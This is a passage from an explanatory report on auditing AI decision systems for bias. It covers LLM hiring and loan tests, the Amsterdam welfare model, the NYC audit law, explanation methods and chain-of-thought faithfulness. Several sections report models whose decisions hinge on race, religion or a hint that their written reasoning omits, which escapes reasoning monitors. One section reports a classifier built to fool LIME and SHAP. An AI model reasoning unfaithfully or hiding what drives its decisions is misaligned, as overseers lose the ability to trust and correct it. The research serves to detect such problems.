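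*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models, each on 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles that differed only in whether the name was typically White or typically Black. GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, accepted only the White candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443, a difference of 2.12 percentage points. This is about the same as in the worked example, but with this many pairs, chance is not a plausible explanation. Two newer models had shifts of about 0.4 points in favour of Black candidates. These shifts were statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, but not after correcting for testing 14 models.

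### Searching for biases that nobody has listed

A paired test can reveal a bias only if somebody thinks to test the attribute involved. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for attributes in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looking for biases that a model's chain of thought does not mention and that someone monitoring the reasoning would therefore miss.

They first selected 30 varied inputs for each task. OpenAI's o3, a language model, used only these inputs, without the tested model's answers, to propose attributes that might influence a biased person. For each attribute, another model then wrote two versions of many inputs, one that made the attribute more prominent and one that removed or reversed it.

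The edits sometimes changed more than the intended attribute. For example, to vary the prestige of a candidate's school, the model replaced a bachelor's degree from Harvard with a lower degree from a community college, which also changed the level of education. A third model rated whether each pair differed only in the intended attribute, and the researchers discarded 42% of the attributes based on its ratings.

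The researchers tested the rest with McNemar's test and applied the Bonferroni correction. They started with about 200 inputs and doubled the number at each stage. They stopped early when the evidence was very strong or an attribute had almost no chance of reaching significance, which saved about a third of the computation. They also discarded an attribute if the model cited it as a reason in more than 30% of either its ordinary responses or those where the decision flipped.

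The tests covered seven models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast and two sizes of Gemma 3 (12B and 27B). Each model decided whether to interview job candidates, approve loans and admit university applicants. The job test used 1,336 résumés paired with a job description. The 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications were synthetic.

The search found 52 unmentioned biases, with shifts of between 1.5 and 6.0 percentage points and an average of 3.4. Some of the larger ones were:

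| Task | Model | Applicants the model favoured | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Claude Sonnet 4 | Women | 5.1 |
| Hiring | QwQ-32B | Black candidates | 5.1 |
| Hiring | QwQ-32B | Spanish speakers | 4.0 |
| Loans | Claude Sonnet 4 | Ethnic minorities | 6.0 |
| Loans | Gemma 3 27B | People who wrote flawless English | 4.8 |
| Loans | Gemma 3 27B | People who wrote formally | 4.4 |
| Admissions | QwQ-32B | Women | 6.0 |
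| Admissions | Gemma 3 12B | People with minority-sounding names | 5.8 |

Every gender bias favoured women, and every racial or ethnic bias favoured minorities. Earlier researchers had found both kinds of bias by hand, but the preferences for Spanish, flawless English and formal writing were new findings.

Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one, calling the applicant's debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern, and approved the other on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Across 2,500 such pairs, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. The reported p-value implies that the decisions differed within roughly 350 pairs, with about 220 favouring the minority religion and 130 going against it. The model cited religion as a reason in only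 12.4% of the responses in those pairs.

Another pair described a janitor with an income of $156,564. When the application listed him as Caucasian, the same model flagged the income as implausible for a janitor and possibly fraudulent. When it listed him as African American, the model described the income as strong and approved the loan. Either argument might convince a reader who saw only one application.

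### What the automated search can miss

The researchers tested their method by instructing Gemma 3 27B to favour certain loan applicants, either secretly or openly. The method found 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly excluded all 40 that the model had been told to state.

Its results still depend on artificial edits, and a model may respond differently to real applications. An edit may also combine several signals. Spanish, for instance, is a skill but can also suggest an ethnic background. In a follow-up with four other models, adding Spanish to a résumé raised acceptances by 3.5 to 5 points, while French and German had little effect. This suggests that ethnicity was part of the reason, although the follow-up had only 200 pairs per language and did not correct for multiple tests.

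The method also relies on AI judges. The judge that decided whether a response had cited an attribute agreed with human labels in 84% of cases. Another judge, which rated the edits on a five-point scale, came within one point of a human's rating in 80% of cases. The judges sometimes confused mentioning an attribute with using it as a reason. For example, Grok often mentioned an applicant's background and then called it irrelevant. If a judge counted that mention as a reason, the researchers could discard a real bias.

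The 30% limit is also a choice, but Arcuschin and colleagues found that moving it to 20% or 40% would reclassify only a few per cent of the attributes, because models usually cited an attribute either rarely or most of the time. An attribute counts as "unmentioned" if the model seldom mentions it, so the search can miss attributes that are mentioned more often but have a much larger effect than those it reports. In their hiring test, the preference for good English shifted decisions by 21.5 points, more than any bias in their main results, but the search did not report it because the model cited it in 79% of responses.

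Small biases are also likely to go undetected. With 1,600 pairs, a fifth of them flipping, and a corrected significance threshold of 0.001, a shift must be about 4.6 points to have an 80% chance of detection. An attribute that the main search did not report can affect decisions as much as one it did. When the researchers separately repeated some of the hiring tests on Gemma 3 12B with newly written edits, willingness to relocate, which the search had not reported as significant, raised acceptances by 2.2 to 3.1 points. Being Black, which the search had reported as a bias in another model, raised them by 2.0 to 2.3 points.

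### Bias that appears only in realistic tests

A model may also pass a paired test because the test leaves out something that matters in real use. Developers often add an instruction to ignore race and gender to prevent discrimination, and earlier studies found that this worked. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) repeated such tests with four anti-bias instructions. In the simple versions, the gaps between groups were again close to zero.

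The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The anti-bias instructions stayed the same, but gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared in interview rates. The largest change was in Mistral Small 24B, where the gap between Black and White candidates rose from 2 to 11 points.

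The effects were hard to predict. When GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had to answer only yes or no, information about Meta, the owner of Facebook, produced racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, but one returned in an older version of Claude when the researchers added the top-10% rule. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Removing the passages that emphasise diversity from Meta's description of its culture made little difference to the bias.

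The models' reasoning gave no warning. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's race or gender changed, and the reasoning never mentioned either as a factor. (A chain of thought can leave out the real reason for an answer in other tasks too.)

To test a signal of race other than names, the researchers removed the candidates' names and added membership of an alumni group from either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mainly White one, such as Georgetown. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. Colleges differ in more than race, so this result alone does not prove that the models responded to race.

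Editing the models' activations gave better evidence. Using a separate set of artificial examples, Karvonen and Marks computed the average activation for examples about Black people and the average for examples about White people. The difference between the two averages gives a direction in activation space that roughly corresponds to race. They found a direction for gender in the same way. As a model processed a résumé, they set every activation's value along each direction to the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If the averages along a direction are 4 and 2, for example, the edit sets that value to 3 for every candidate and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

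The edit reduced the gaps in four open models to less than 2.5 points in every test, and usually to less than 1. It also reduced the preference for candidates from historically Black colleges, even though the examples used to make the edit included no such colleges, so the models had probably been inferring race from the college. The edited models scored 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points lower on a test of general knowledge.

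Only someone with access to a model's activations can make this edit, so an employer who uses a model over the internet can measure the bias but cannot remove it this way. The experiments left out detailed job descriptions and covered only two races and two genders, so they do not show how large the gaps would be in a real hiring process.

### Why studies disagree about the direction

These two studies found preferences for women and minorities, but in Tan and colleagues' 18 models, Chinese men most often came first, and Indian and Malay candidates generally did worst. The gap between the best- and worst-treated groups averaged 6 to 7 percentage points. Asking the models to explain their decisions did not reliably reduce this gap.

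The disagreement is partly due to changes in the models. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured White candidates and men, whereas every later model they tested either favoured Black candidates, by up to 3.0 points, or had no clear racial preference. Most of the later models also favoured women. Developers may have overcorrected when they trained newer models to avoid discrimination, but neither Gao and colleagues nor Arcuschin and colleagues tested this directly.

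Tan's models were also recent, so their age cannot explain the results. But Tan's résumés signalled ethnicity through languages and hobbies rather than names, and the choice of signal can change the result. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with millions of prompts asking for medical, salary and legal advice. The prompts indicated the user's race by a name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit label. When GPT-5.2 gave legal advice, some of these signals suggested a bias in favour of Black users and others a bias against them. Typically Black and typically White names changed the answers in almost identical ways, so a test that used only names would have found little bias.

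Forcing a model to choose between candidates can also make it look more biased than it does when ties are allowed. Chen and Xiao had models compare two résumés with equal qualifications. When the models had to pick a winner, they selected one group at 0.39 times the rate of the comparison group. But they mostly chose whichever candidate came first, and they also favored résumés with an extra section. When the researchers allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared one at least 94% of the time, and the disparity disappeared.

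In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that many models chose one of two equally qualified candidates even when they could decline to choose. For some jobs, such as software engineer, certain models favoured Black candidates and women. The researchers also tested pairs in which one candidate was clearly better qualified. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better candidate 96% of the time, but many models did worse, and a paired test that measured only bias would not have revealed those errors.

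Even a tiny difference in scores can matter if an employer interviews only the candidates with the top score, because a candidate who scores 89 may be left off the shortlist when another scores 90. Tan and colleagues measured how often each group reached the top score, while Chen and Xiao's figure of 0.13 points is an average difference, so the two results can both be right.

Context can also reduce bias. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of hiring models in India, found little or no average bias between groups when the models had a clear job description. It adds that the lack of a significant result does not show that the models are neutral. None of these studies is enough to conclude that a particular model favours a particular group. To find out, an employer has to test the model it uses, with its own instructions and with résumés like those it receives.

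### What an average hides

An overall shift of zero can hide opposite biases in two groups. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 pairs that differ in gender, half with applicants from one ethnic group and half from another. In the first 500 pairs, 35 decisions flip in favour of the woman and 10 in favour of the man, a 5-point advantage for women. In the other 500, the numbers are reversed. Across all 1,000 pairs, 45 decisions flip in each direction, so McNemar's test detects no gender bias, although the p-value within each ethnic group is about 0.0002.

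Tan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they had models compare candidates directly. Men ranked above women among Chinese and Caucasian candidates but below them among Indian and Malay candidates. When the models instead scored each résumé separately, men ranked above women in all four groups.

Testers can look at subgroups separately, but the number of subgroups grows quickly with the number of attributes. Ten attributes with two values each give 1,024 combinations, so a test with 10,000 pairs would have about ten pairs for each. Testing every combination would also require a much stricter threshold for statistical significance. In live systems, organisations often do not know which group each person belongs to.

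### Why a measured shift does not settle what is unfair

A tester who has measured a bias precisely still has to decide whether it is unfair, and common definitions of fairness can conflict. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan. In group A, 60 would repay the loan, compared with 30 in group B. In both groups, a model approves 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would not.

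| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 60 | 30 |
| Approved applicants who would repay | 48 | 24 |
| Approved applicants who would not repay | 8 | 14 |
| Approval rate | 56% | 38% |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 86% | 63% |

The model is fair if fairness means equal error rates, because people who would repay have the same chance of approval in either group. It fails two other definitions, one requiring equal approval rates for both groups and the other requiring that approved applicants be equally likely to repay, whichever group they belong to.

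No adjustment to the model can make approval rates, error rates and repayment among approved applicants all equal across the two groups. A perfect model would approve only the people who would repay, 60 from group A and 30 from group B, so its approval rates would differ. If the lender made it approve 45 from each group, it would refuse 15 people in group A who would repay and approve 15 in group B who would not. Except in special cases, when repayment rates differ between groups, an imperfect model cannot have both equal error rates and equal repayment among the people it approves.

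Two measures of bias conflicted in a dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the program wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as White defendants. The company that made it replied that a given score meant about the same risk of reoffending for both groups. Both statements can be true if the groups' recorded reoffending rates differ.

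A paired test uses yet another standard, that changing one attribute should not change the decision. The model that used applicants' districts would pass a paired test on group membership, because group membership was not one of its inputs. Its approval rate would still be 7.2 percentage points higher for group A than for group B, so it would reproduce part of the staff's discrimination. A tester who varied the district would find the preference, but would then have to judge whether a lender may consider the district.

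The biases that Arcuschin and colleagues found require the same judgment. The researchers treat each one as a reason to investigate further, not as proof of discrimination. Few people would defend approving a loan because of the applicant's religion. A preference for flawless English is harder to classify, because careful writing might predict repayment but could also be a proxy for where the applicant was born.

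## What makes deployed systems hard to check

A tester can run paired tests on any model that accepts inputs, but these tests can't show whether flawless English predicts repayment. That requires following real borrowers and recording who repaid. A deployed model makes decisions about real people every day, so its owner could collect better evidence than any test provides. But the records usually have gaps, and outsiders seldom see them.

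### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

Many American hospitals offer patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. This help is expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to predict who will need the most care. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers apply such software to about 200 million people a year.

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used products, using a large hospital's records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The software gave each patient a risk score based on the previous year's insurance claims, which listed age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but it did not use race. The hospital automatically selected patients in the top 3% of scores for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone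 else in the top 45%.

At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, although patients with the same score should be about equally ill. Blood tests and blood-pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker. The researchers then simulated removing this gap by replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of the selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

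This happened because the developers had trained the software to predict how much a patient would cost the following year, as a stand-in for how much care the patient would need. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year. Possible reasons include poorer access to care and lower trust in doctors. An accurate cost prediction therefore underestimates how ill Black patients are.

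Ordinary checks would have missed this bias. A paired test that changed only a patient's race would have found no effect, because race was not an input. The model would also have done well when tested against the developers' own target, cost, since Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. In the top 5% of scores, the average was $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

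To see how much the prediction target mattered, the researchers trained three new models on the same inputs and compared the 3% of patients that each model ranked highest. Avoidable costs are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
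| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models found expensive and ill patients reasonably well, but the share of Black patients almost doubled from the first model to the last. Doctors' judgement corrected little of the original bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had drawn patients at random from each level of risk.

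The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Obermeyer and colleagues could find the cause because they had the inputs, the scores and data on the patients' later health, and knew what the software was trained to predict. They did not have to work out how the software arrived at any particular score. They write that without an algorithm's training data, objective and method, researchers "can only guess" at why a disparity arises.

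### Outcomes that nobody observes

The hospital had health records for patients on both sides of the cutoff. Many organisations learn the outcome only for the people they accept.

Suppose a lender's model approves 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 570 of them repay. The lender can count 30 mistakes, but it can't tell from its records how many of the 400 people it refused would have repaid. The model's error rate is 7% (70 wrong decisions) if 40 of them would have repaid, and 33% (330 wrong decisions) if 300 would have.

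Retraining on these records can preserve the mistakes. If the model refuses nearly everyone from one district, the new data will contain almost nobody from that district who repaid, so retraining is unlikely to correct the refusals. An employer has the same problem, because it never finds out how well the rejected candidates would have done the job.

The lender can approve a few refused applicants at random to see whether they repay. If it approves 40 of the 400 and 30 repay, about 75% of the refused applicants would probably have repaid, with a 95% interval of roughly 60% to 86%. A lender can choose to accept the loss on the ten unpaid loans, but in other settings the burden falls on other people. A welfare office that wants to know how much fraud it misses has to investigate people at random, and most of them will have done nothing wrong.

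### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam's welfare department wanted to investigate fewer applicants while finding more of the incorrect applications, so it built a model, Smart Check, to take over the first screening from caseworkers. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* (Lighthouse Reports, 2025) describes the result. Lighthouse, an investigative newsroom, worked with *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*, and the city gave them several versions of the model, according to the Pulitzer Center, an American journalism organisation.

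Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine with 15 inputs. This type of model has a curve for each input, which shows how much each value raises or lowers the score, and it adds up the contributions. It may also include contributions from some pairs of inputs. Training builds the curves from many small corrections, but people can read the finished curves. None of the inputs directly stated an applicant's gender or ethnicity, although the designers knew that some might act as proxies. When a score exceeded 0.56, an investigator took over and could ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home.

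The city trained the model on past investigations, so it had labels only for people someone had already chosen to investigate. More than half of these examples were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of benefit recipients. The city also admitted that the labels depended on subjective judgement.

Lighthouse Reports compared the first model's treatment of applicants with and without Dutch nationality in four ways:

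| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse on every measure except the last. The city chose to equalise the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This share is also easier to calculate, because staff need to investigate only the people the model flags. For the measure in the third row, they would also need to know how many of the unflagged people had done nothing wrong.

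The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The caseworkers had a different bias in their own decisions. They were more likely to wrongly investigate women than men, and Dutch applicants appeared to fare worse than non-Dutch ones.

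To correct the model, the city reweighted the training examples. An example with a weight of 2 contributes as much to the loss as two ordinary examples. Among the applicants labelled "investigation worthy", the city gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less. Among the other applicants it did the opposite. After retraining, the wrongly flagged shares of Western and non-Western applicants were almost equal. The City of Amsterdam wrote in the Dutch government's register of algorithms that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. But the correction widened a gap that the city had not targeted, between full-time parents, who were already more likely to be wrongly flagged, and other applicants.

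From June to August 2023, the city used the corrected model on all incoming applications. Most of the measured biases reversed. The model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations rather than fewer, and those investigations were hardly more likely to find a problem. The city could no longer compare the model with its caseworkers, because the model had replaced them in the first screening. The city shelved the project in November 2023.

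### When the population changes

False alarms probably increased because a smaller share of applications needed investigating in real use than in the training data. Suppose a model flags 70% of applications that need investigating and 30% of those that don't. If half of 1,000 applications in the training data need investigating, the model flags 350 correctly and 150 wrongly. If only 7% of 1,000 applications need it in real use, the model flags 49 correctly and 279 wrongly. The share of false alarms among flagged applications rises from 30% to 85%, although the model's parameters haven't changed. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the city could have dealt with this by raising the threshold of 0.56.

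The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. It may have come from drift, a change after training in the people a model assesses or in how their attributes relate to the correct answer. The city had adjusted the model on old applications, and the weights that balanced errors among those applicants would not necessarily do so among the applicants of 2023. Chance may also have contributed, since three months of applications may include few people from some groups.

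Both problems arose even though the city could see how each of the 15 inputs affected the score. The curves could not show whether the old investigators had labelled people correctly or who would apply the following summer. A large neural network would have had the same unreliable labels and changing population, and the city would also have been unable to check which inputs produced a high score or notice a curve that made no sense.

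### Hiring tools and missing group data

Amsterdam could at least compare applicants by nationality. Lighthouse received results for eight characteristics, but ethnic descent was not among them, so a Dutch citizen whose parents came from Morocco was counted as Dutch. Organisations often have no demographic data of this kind, because applicants decline to give it or privacy law discourages collecting it.

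New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers software that employers use to score or select candidates. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, employers must ensure that such a tool has had a bias audit and give the required notices before using it. An independent auditor must repeat the audit every year, and employers must publish a summary.

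The audit compares selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 40%/50%, or 0.8. For tools that give scores, the audit uses the share of each group that scores above the median. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a possible problem, but this is a rule of thumb, and the law sets no pass mark. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes that employers don't have to act on the result.

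Another 50 people might also have applied without stating their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool selected none of them, the women's selection rate would be 40/150 and the impact ratio about 0.53. If it selected all 50, the rate would be 90/150 and the ratio 1.2. The published ratio of 0.8 is therefore compatible with either serious bias against women or a preference for them.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, did this calculation for the audits published up to November 2024. Of the 116 they found, 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants. In several, the applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. In the worst case, where all the missing applicants belong to whichever group is being checked, 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. This case is unlikely. If the missing applicants have the same mix of groups as the others, the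 figure falls to 28%.

Even with complete group data, some audits would be uninformative. The law allows an employer to rely on pooled data from several companies that use the same tool, so an audit may contain little or no data about the employer that publishes it. Where real data are scarce, auditors may use test data, and at least one audit used randomly generated scores, which contain no information about how the tool treats candidates. An impact ratio also compares only who was selected. It cannot show whether the tool picked the candidates who would have done the job best, because nobody observes how the rejected ones would have performed.

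### Models that change without notice

Many organisations use a model over the internet instead of running their own copy, so the provider can replace it under the same name. A change that improves one behaviour may alter others. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o was released and withdrawn within a week, so a yearly audit could have missed it. The direction of a bias can also change, as it did between GPT-3.5 and some of the later models that Gao and colleagues tested. An employer that had corrected for the old bias could then make the new one worse.

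Gerchick and colleagues compared audits from 2023 and 2024 but could not tell whether a different impact ratio came from a different model or from different applicants, because the audits gave no version number or other sign of whether a tool had changed substantially. They found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023. Some employers or auditors had posted the new audit at the same web address as the old one, so the earlier results were available only to people who had saved a copy.

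An employer can check whether a provider has changed its model by running the same test cases at regular intervals. A sudden change in the answers suggests that it has, although small shifts will go unnoticed unless there are many test cases. A version number would take less work and be more reliable, and Gerchick and colleagues recommend that audit laws require one.

### Enforcement in New York and delay in Europe

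A duty to test has little effect if nobody checks the tests. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's account, summarizes the main findings for July 2023 to June 2025. The city relied on complaints to find violations, but when the Comptroller's staff called its hotline about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the right department. City officials found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material.

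There are also few published audits. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies, although more than 98% of these companies use software to manage applications. The others did not necessarily break the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether their software meets that description.

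The city agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. The law remains in force, and the department now has more technical staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), another law firm's report, describes a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, announced in September 2026. In October the department proposed a rule that would prevent companies from escaping liability under consumer-protection law by blaming the technology they used.

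Other laws make a bad result riskier for employers. Since December 2025, New York State's human rights law has expressly covered practices with a discriminatory effect, even if nobody intended it. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 prohibits employers from using AI that has such an effect. It also bans using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Zip codes can reveal group membership, as districts did in the lending example, but the Illinois law covers only employment.

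On paper, the European Union's AI Act goes further than New York's law. It treats many uses in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits as high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems must use relevant and sufficiently representative training and test data, examine the data for possible biases, test the system against measures defined in advance, and monitor it in use. The Act also gives developers limited permission to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when they need it to detect and correct bias, which would help with missing group data.

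These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for systems in areas such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and require developers of the most capable models to evaluate them for serious risks. If a company uses one of these models to rank résumés, the developer must have evaluated the model, but the Act does not yet require anyone to test the ranking for bias. Existing laws against discrimination still apply.

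### Access for outside auditors

Most outside auditors have only black-box access to a model, which means they can choose its inputs and see its outputs. White-box access would also let them see its parameters and activations. In *Opening AI's black box* (2026), Scheffler quotes the computer scientist Danaé Metaxa, who describes AI audits as a way to learn how a system works by probing it and measuring its outputs.

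One reason to give auditors white-box access is efficiency. An auditor who has the parameters can calculate which change to an input would alter the output most, much as training calculates how to change each weight, and use this to search for failures instead of waiting for them to appear. Angell and colleagues' faster estimates of rare failures and Karvonen and Marks's edits to reduce bias both depended on access to activations. White-box access also helps auditors detect unannounced changes. A developer can give the auditor a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the whole parameter file that changes if any parameter does. If the auditor can later calculate the code for the model in use, they can tell whether it is still the model that passed the audit.

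An auditor needs the training target and records of inputs, decisions and outcomes as well as the model's parameters. The health-care software's parameters alone would not have shown that Black patients receive less care for the same illness, and Smart Check's curves did not show who had been wrongly investigated. For biases that come from labels or a changing population, the records are probably more useful than the parameters.

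Developers' first objection to sharing a model's parameters with outsiders is security. They cannot take back a leaked copy, and whoever has it can train away the model's safeguards or use its parameters to design attacks. This concern is serious for the most capable models, but it is much weaker for software that ranks résumés and has little force for models whose parameters are already public.

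A developer may also have spent a lot on training a model, and a competitor who obtained the parameters would get it for free. A confidentiality agreement reduces this risk but depends on every auditor keeping to it. Public bodies also worry that applicants who know exactly what raises a fraud score will change what they report. Amsterdam nevertheless released its code and documentation, so secrecy is not always necessary, even for a fraud model.

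Privacy was the harder problem in Amsterdam, because European data-protection law prevented the city from sharing individual applicants' records. Lighthouse designed the tests, and the city ran them on the real data and shared only the totals for each group. The same arrangement can protect trade secrets and security, because the model never leaves its owner's computers.

This arrangement is slow and requires trust. Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that the city could have supplied false figures, although it saw no sign of this and the figures largely matched internal reports. The city also could not reproduce its original split of the data into training and test sets, and its figures for the corrected model differed from its published figures by more than rounding could explain. An auditor with direct access to the data and model on the owner's premises can check such discrepancies without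 taking a copy away.

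## What explanations and inspection of a model's internals reveal

An auditor with full access to a model still has to turn its numbers into something a person can understand. Some methods estimate how much each part of the input contributed to an output. Others use the reasoning a language model writes before it answers, or its internal activations. If any of these methods reliably explained why outputs occur, the third premise of the argument would be false, because people could check a model without going through its outputs.

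### Crediting an output to parts of the input

A feature attribution assigns each part of an input a number for how much it contributed to the output. For a photograph, the numbers form a saliency map, an image whose brightest pixels mark the most influential parts. The simplest method calculates a gradient for the pixels instead of the weights, which gives how much the output would change if any one pixel became slightly brighter.

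Two other methods, LIME and SHAP, work for tables and text as well as images. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, makes many altered copies of an input and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting copies close to the original more heavily. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It starts from a baseline input, adds the real features one at a time, and measures how much each addition changes the output. A feature's score is the average change it causes over every possible order of adding the features.

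Suppose a lender's model adds two inputs, steady income and a savings account (each 1 if present and 0 if not), and caps the total at 1. An applicant has both, so the output is 1. Slightly lowering either input leaves the total above the cap, so both gradients are zero. SHAP, using an applicant with neither as the baseline, gives each feature 0.5. Whichever feature is added first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, and SHAP averages over the two orders. LIME fits a linear model to altered copies of the applicant. If there are four copies (both features, only income, only savings, neither) and a copy's weight halves with each feature removed, the best-fitting linear model gives each feature a third.

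| Method | Income | Savings | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | Effect of a very small change |
| LIME | 0.33 | 0.33 | Slope of the best simple fit near this applicant |
| SHAP | 0.5 | 0.5 | Share of the difference from an applicant with neither |

All three results are correct, but they measure different things. Someone who saw only the zeros might conclude that the model ignores savings, although it would approve an applicant who had savings and no income. The computation SHAP requires also grows quickly with the number of features. Two features have two possible orders and 20 have more than 2 × 10^18, so software usually estimates the scores from a sample or uses a shortcut that suits the type of model.

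In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues found that popular methods also often gave conflicting explanations of the same prediction by a real model, and that practitioners mostly used rules of thumb to resolve the conflict.

A saliency map can also look convincing when it has little to do with what the model learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer after another, starting at the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change. Maps from plain gradients did change, but those from guided backpropagation, a popular method, stayed almost the same when the upper layers were random. They still traced the object's outlines, much as a simple edge detector would. A doctor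 could therefore see a neat outline of a tumour on such a map even if the network could not recognise one.

The altered copies that LIME and SHAP use can also be unrealistic, such as a 19-year-old applicant with 30 years of employment. A model's output on such an applicant may reveal little about how it treats real ones. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a classifier could decide real cases by race while both methods often ranked harmless features as most important.

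Even an accurate attribution shows only where in the input the influential information was. The glaucoma models that Sourget and colleagues tested relied on the optic disc, but partly on its apparent size, which is not a sign of disease. An attribution map highlighting the disc would have looked right without revealing that the models used its size.

### Reasoning that leaves out what mattered

A chain of thought is faithful if it includes the factors that influenced the answer. To measure faithfulness, researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change. The faithfulness rate is the share of these changed answers for which the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

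In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested whether 12 open-weight reasoning models acknowledge hints that influence their answers. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint. The hints influenced 10,276 of the 41,832 answers. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale acknowledged the hint most often, in 89.9% of the cases where it influenced the answer, and Seed-1.6-Flash least often, in 39.7%. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. An earlier study by Chen and colleagues had found lower rates, 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

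Models also acknowledged some kinds of hint more often than others. They acknowledged a user's opinion in 53.9% of cases, but their own earlier answer in only 35.5%. A keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a user who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint. The developers of several leading closed models publish only a summary of the reasoning.

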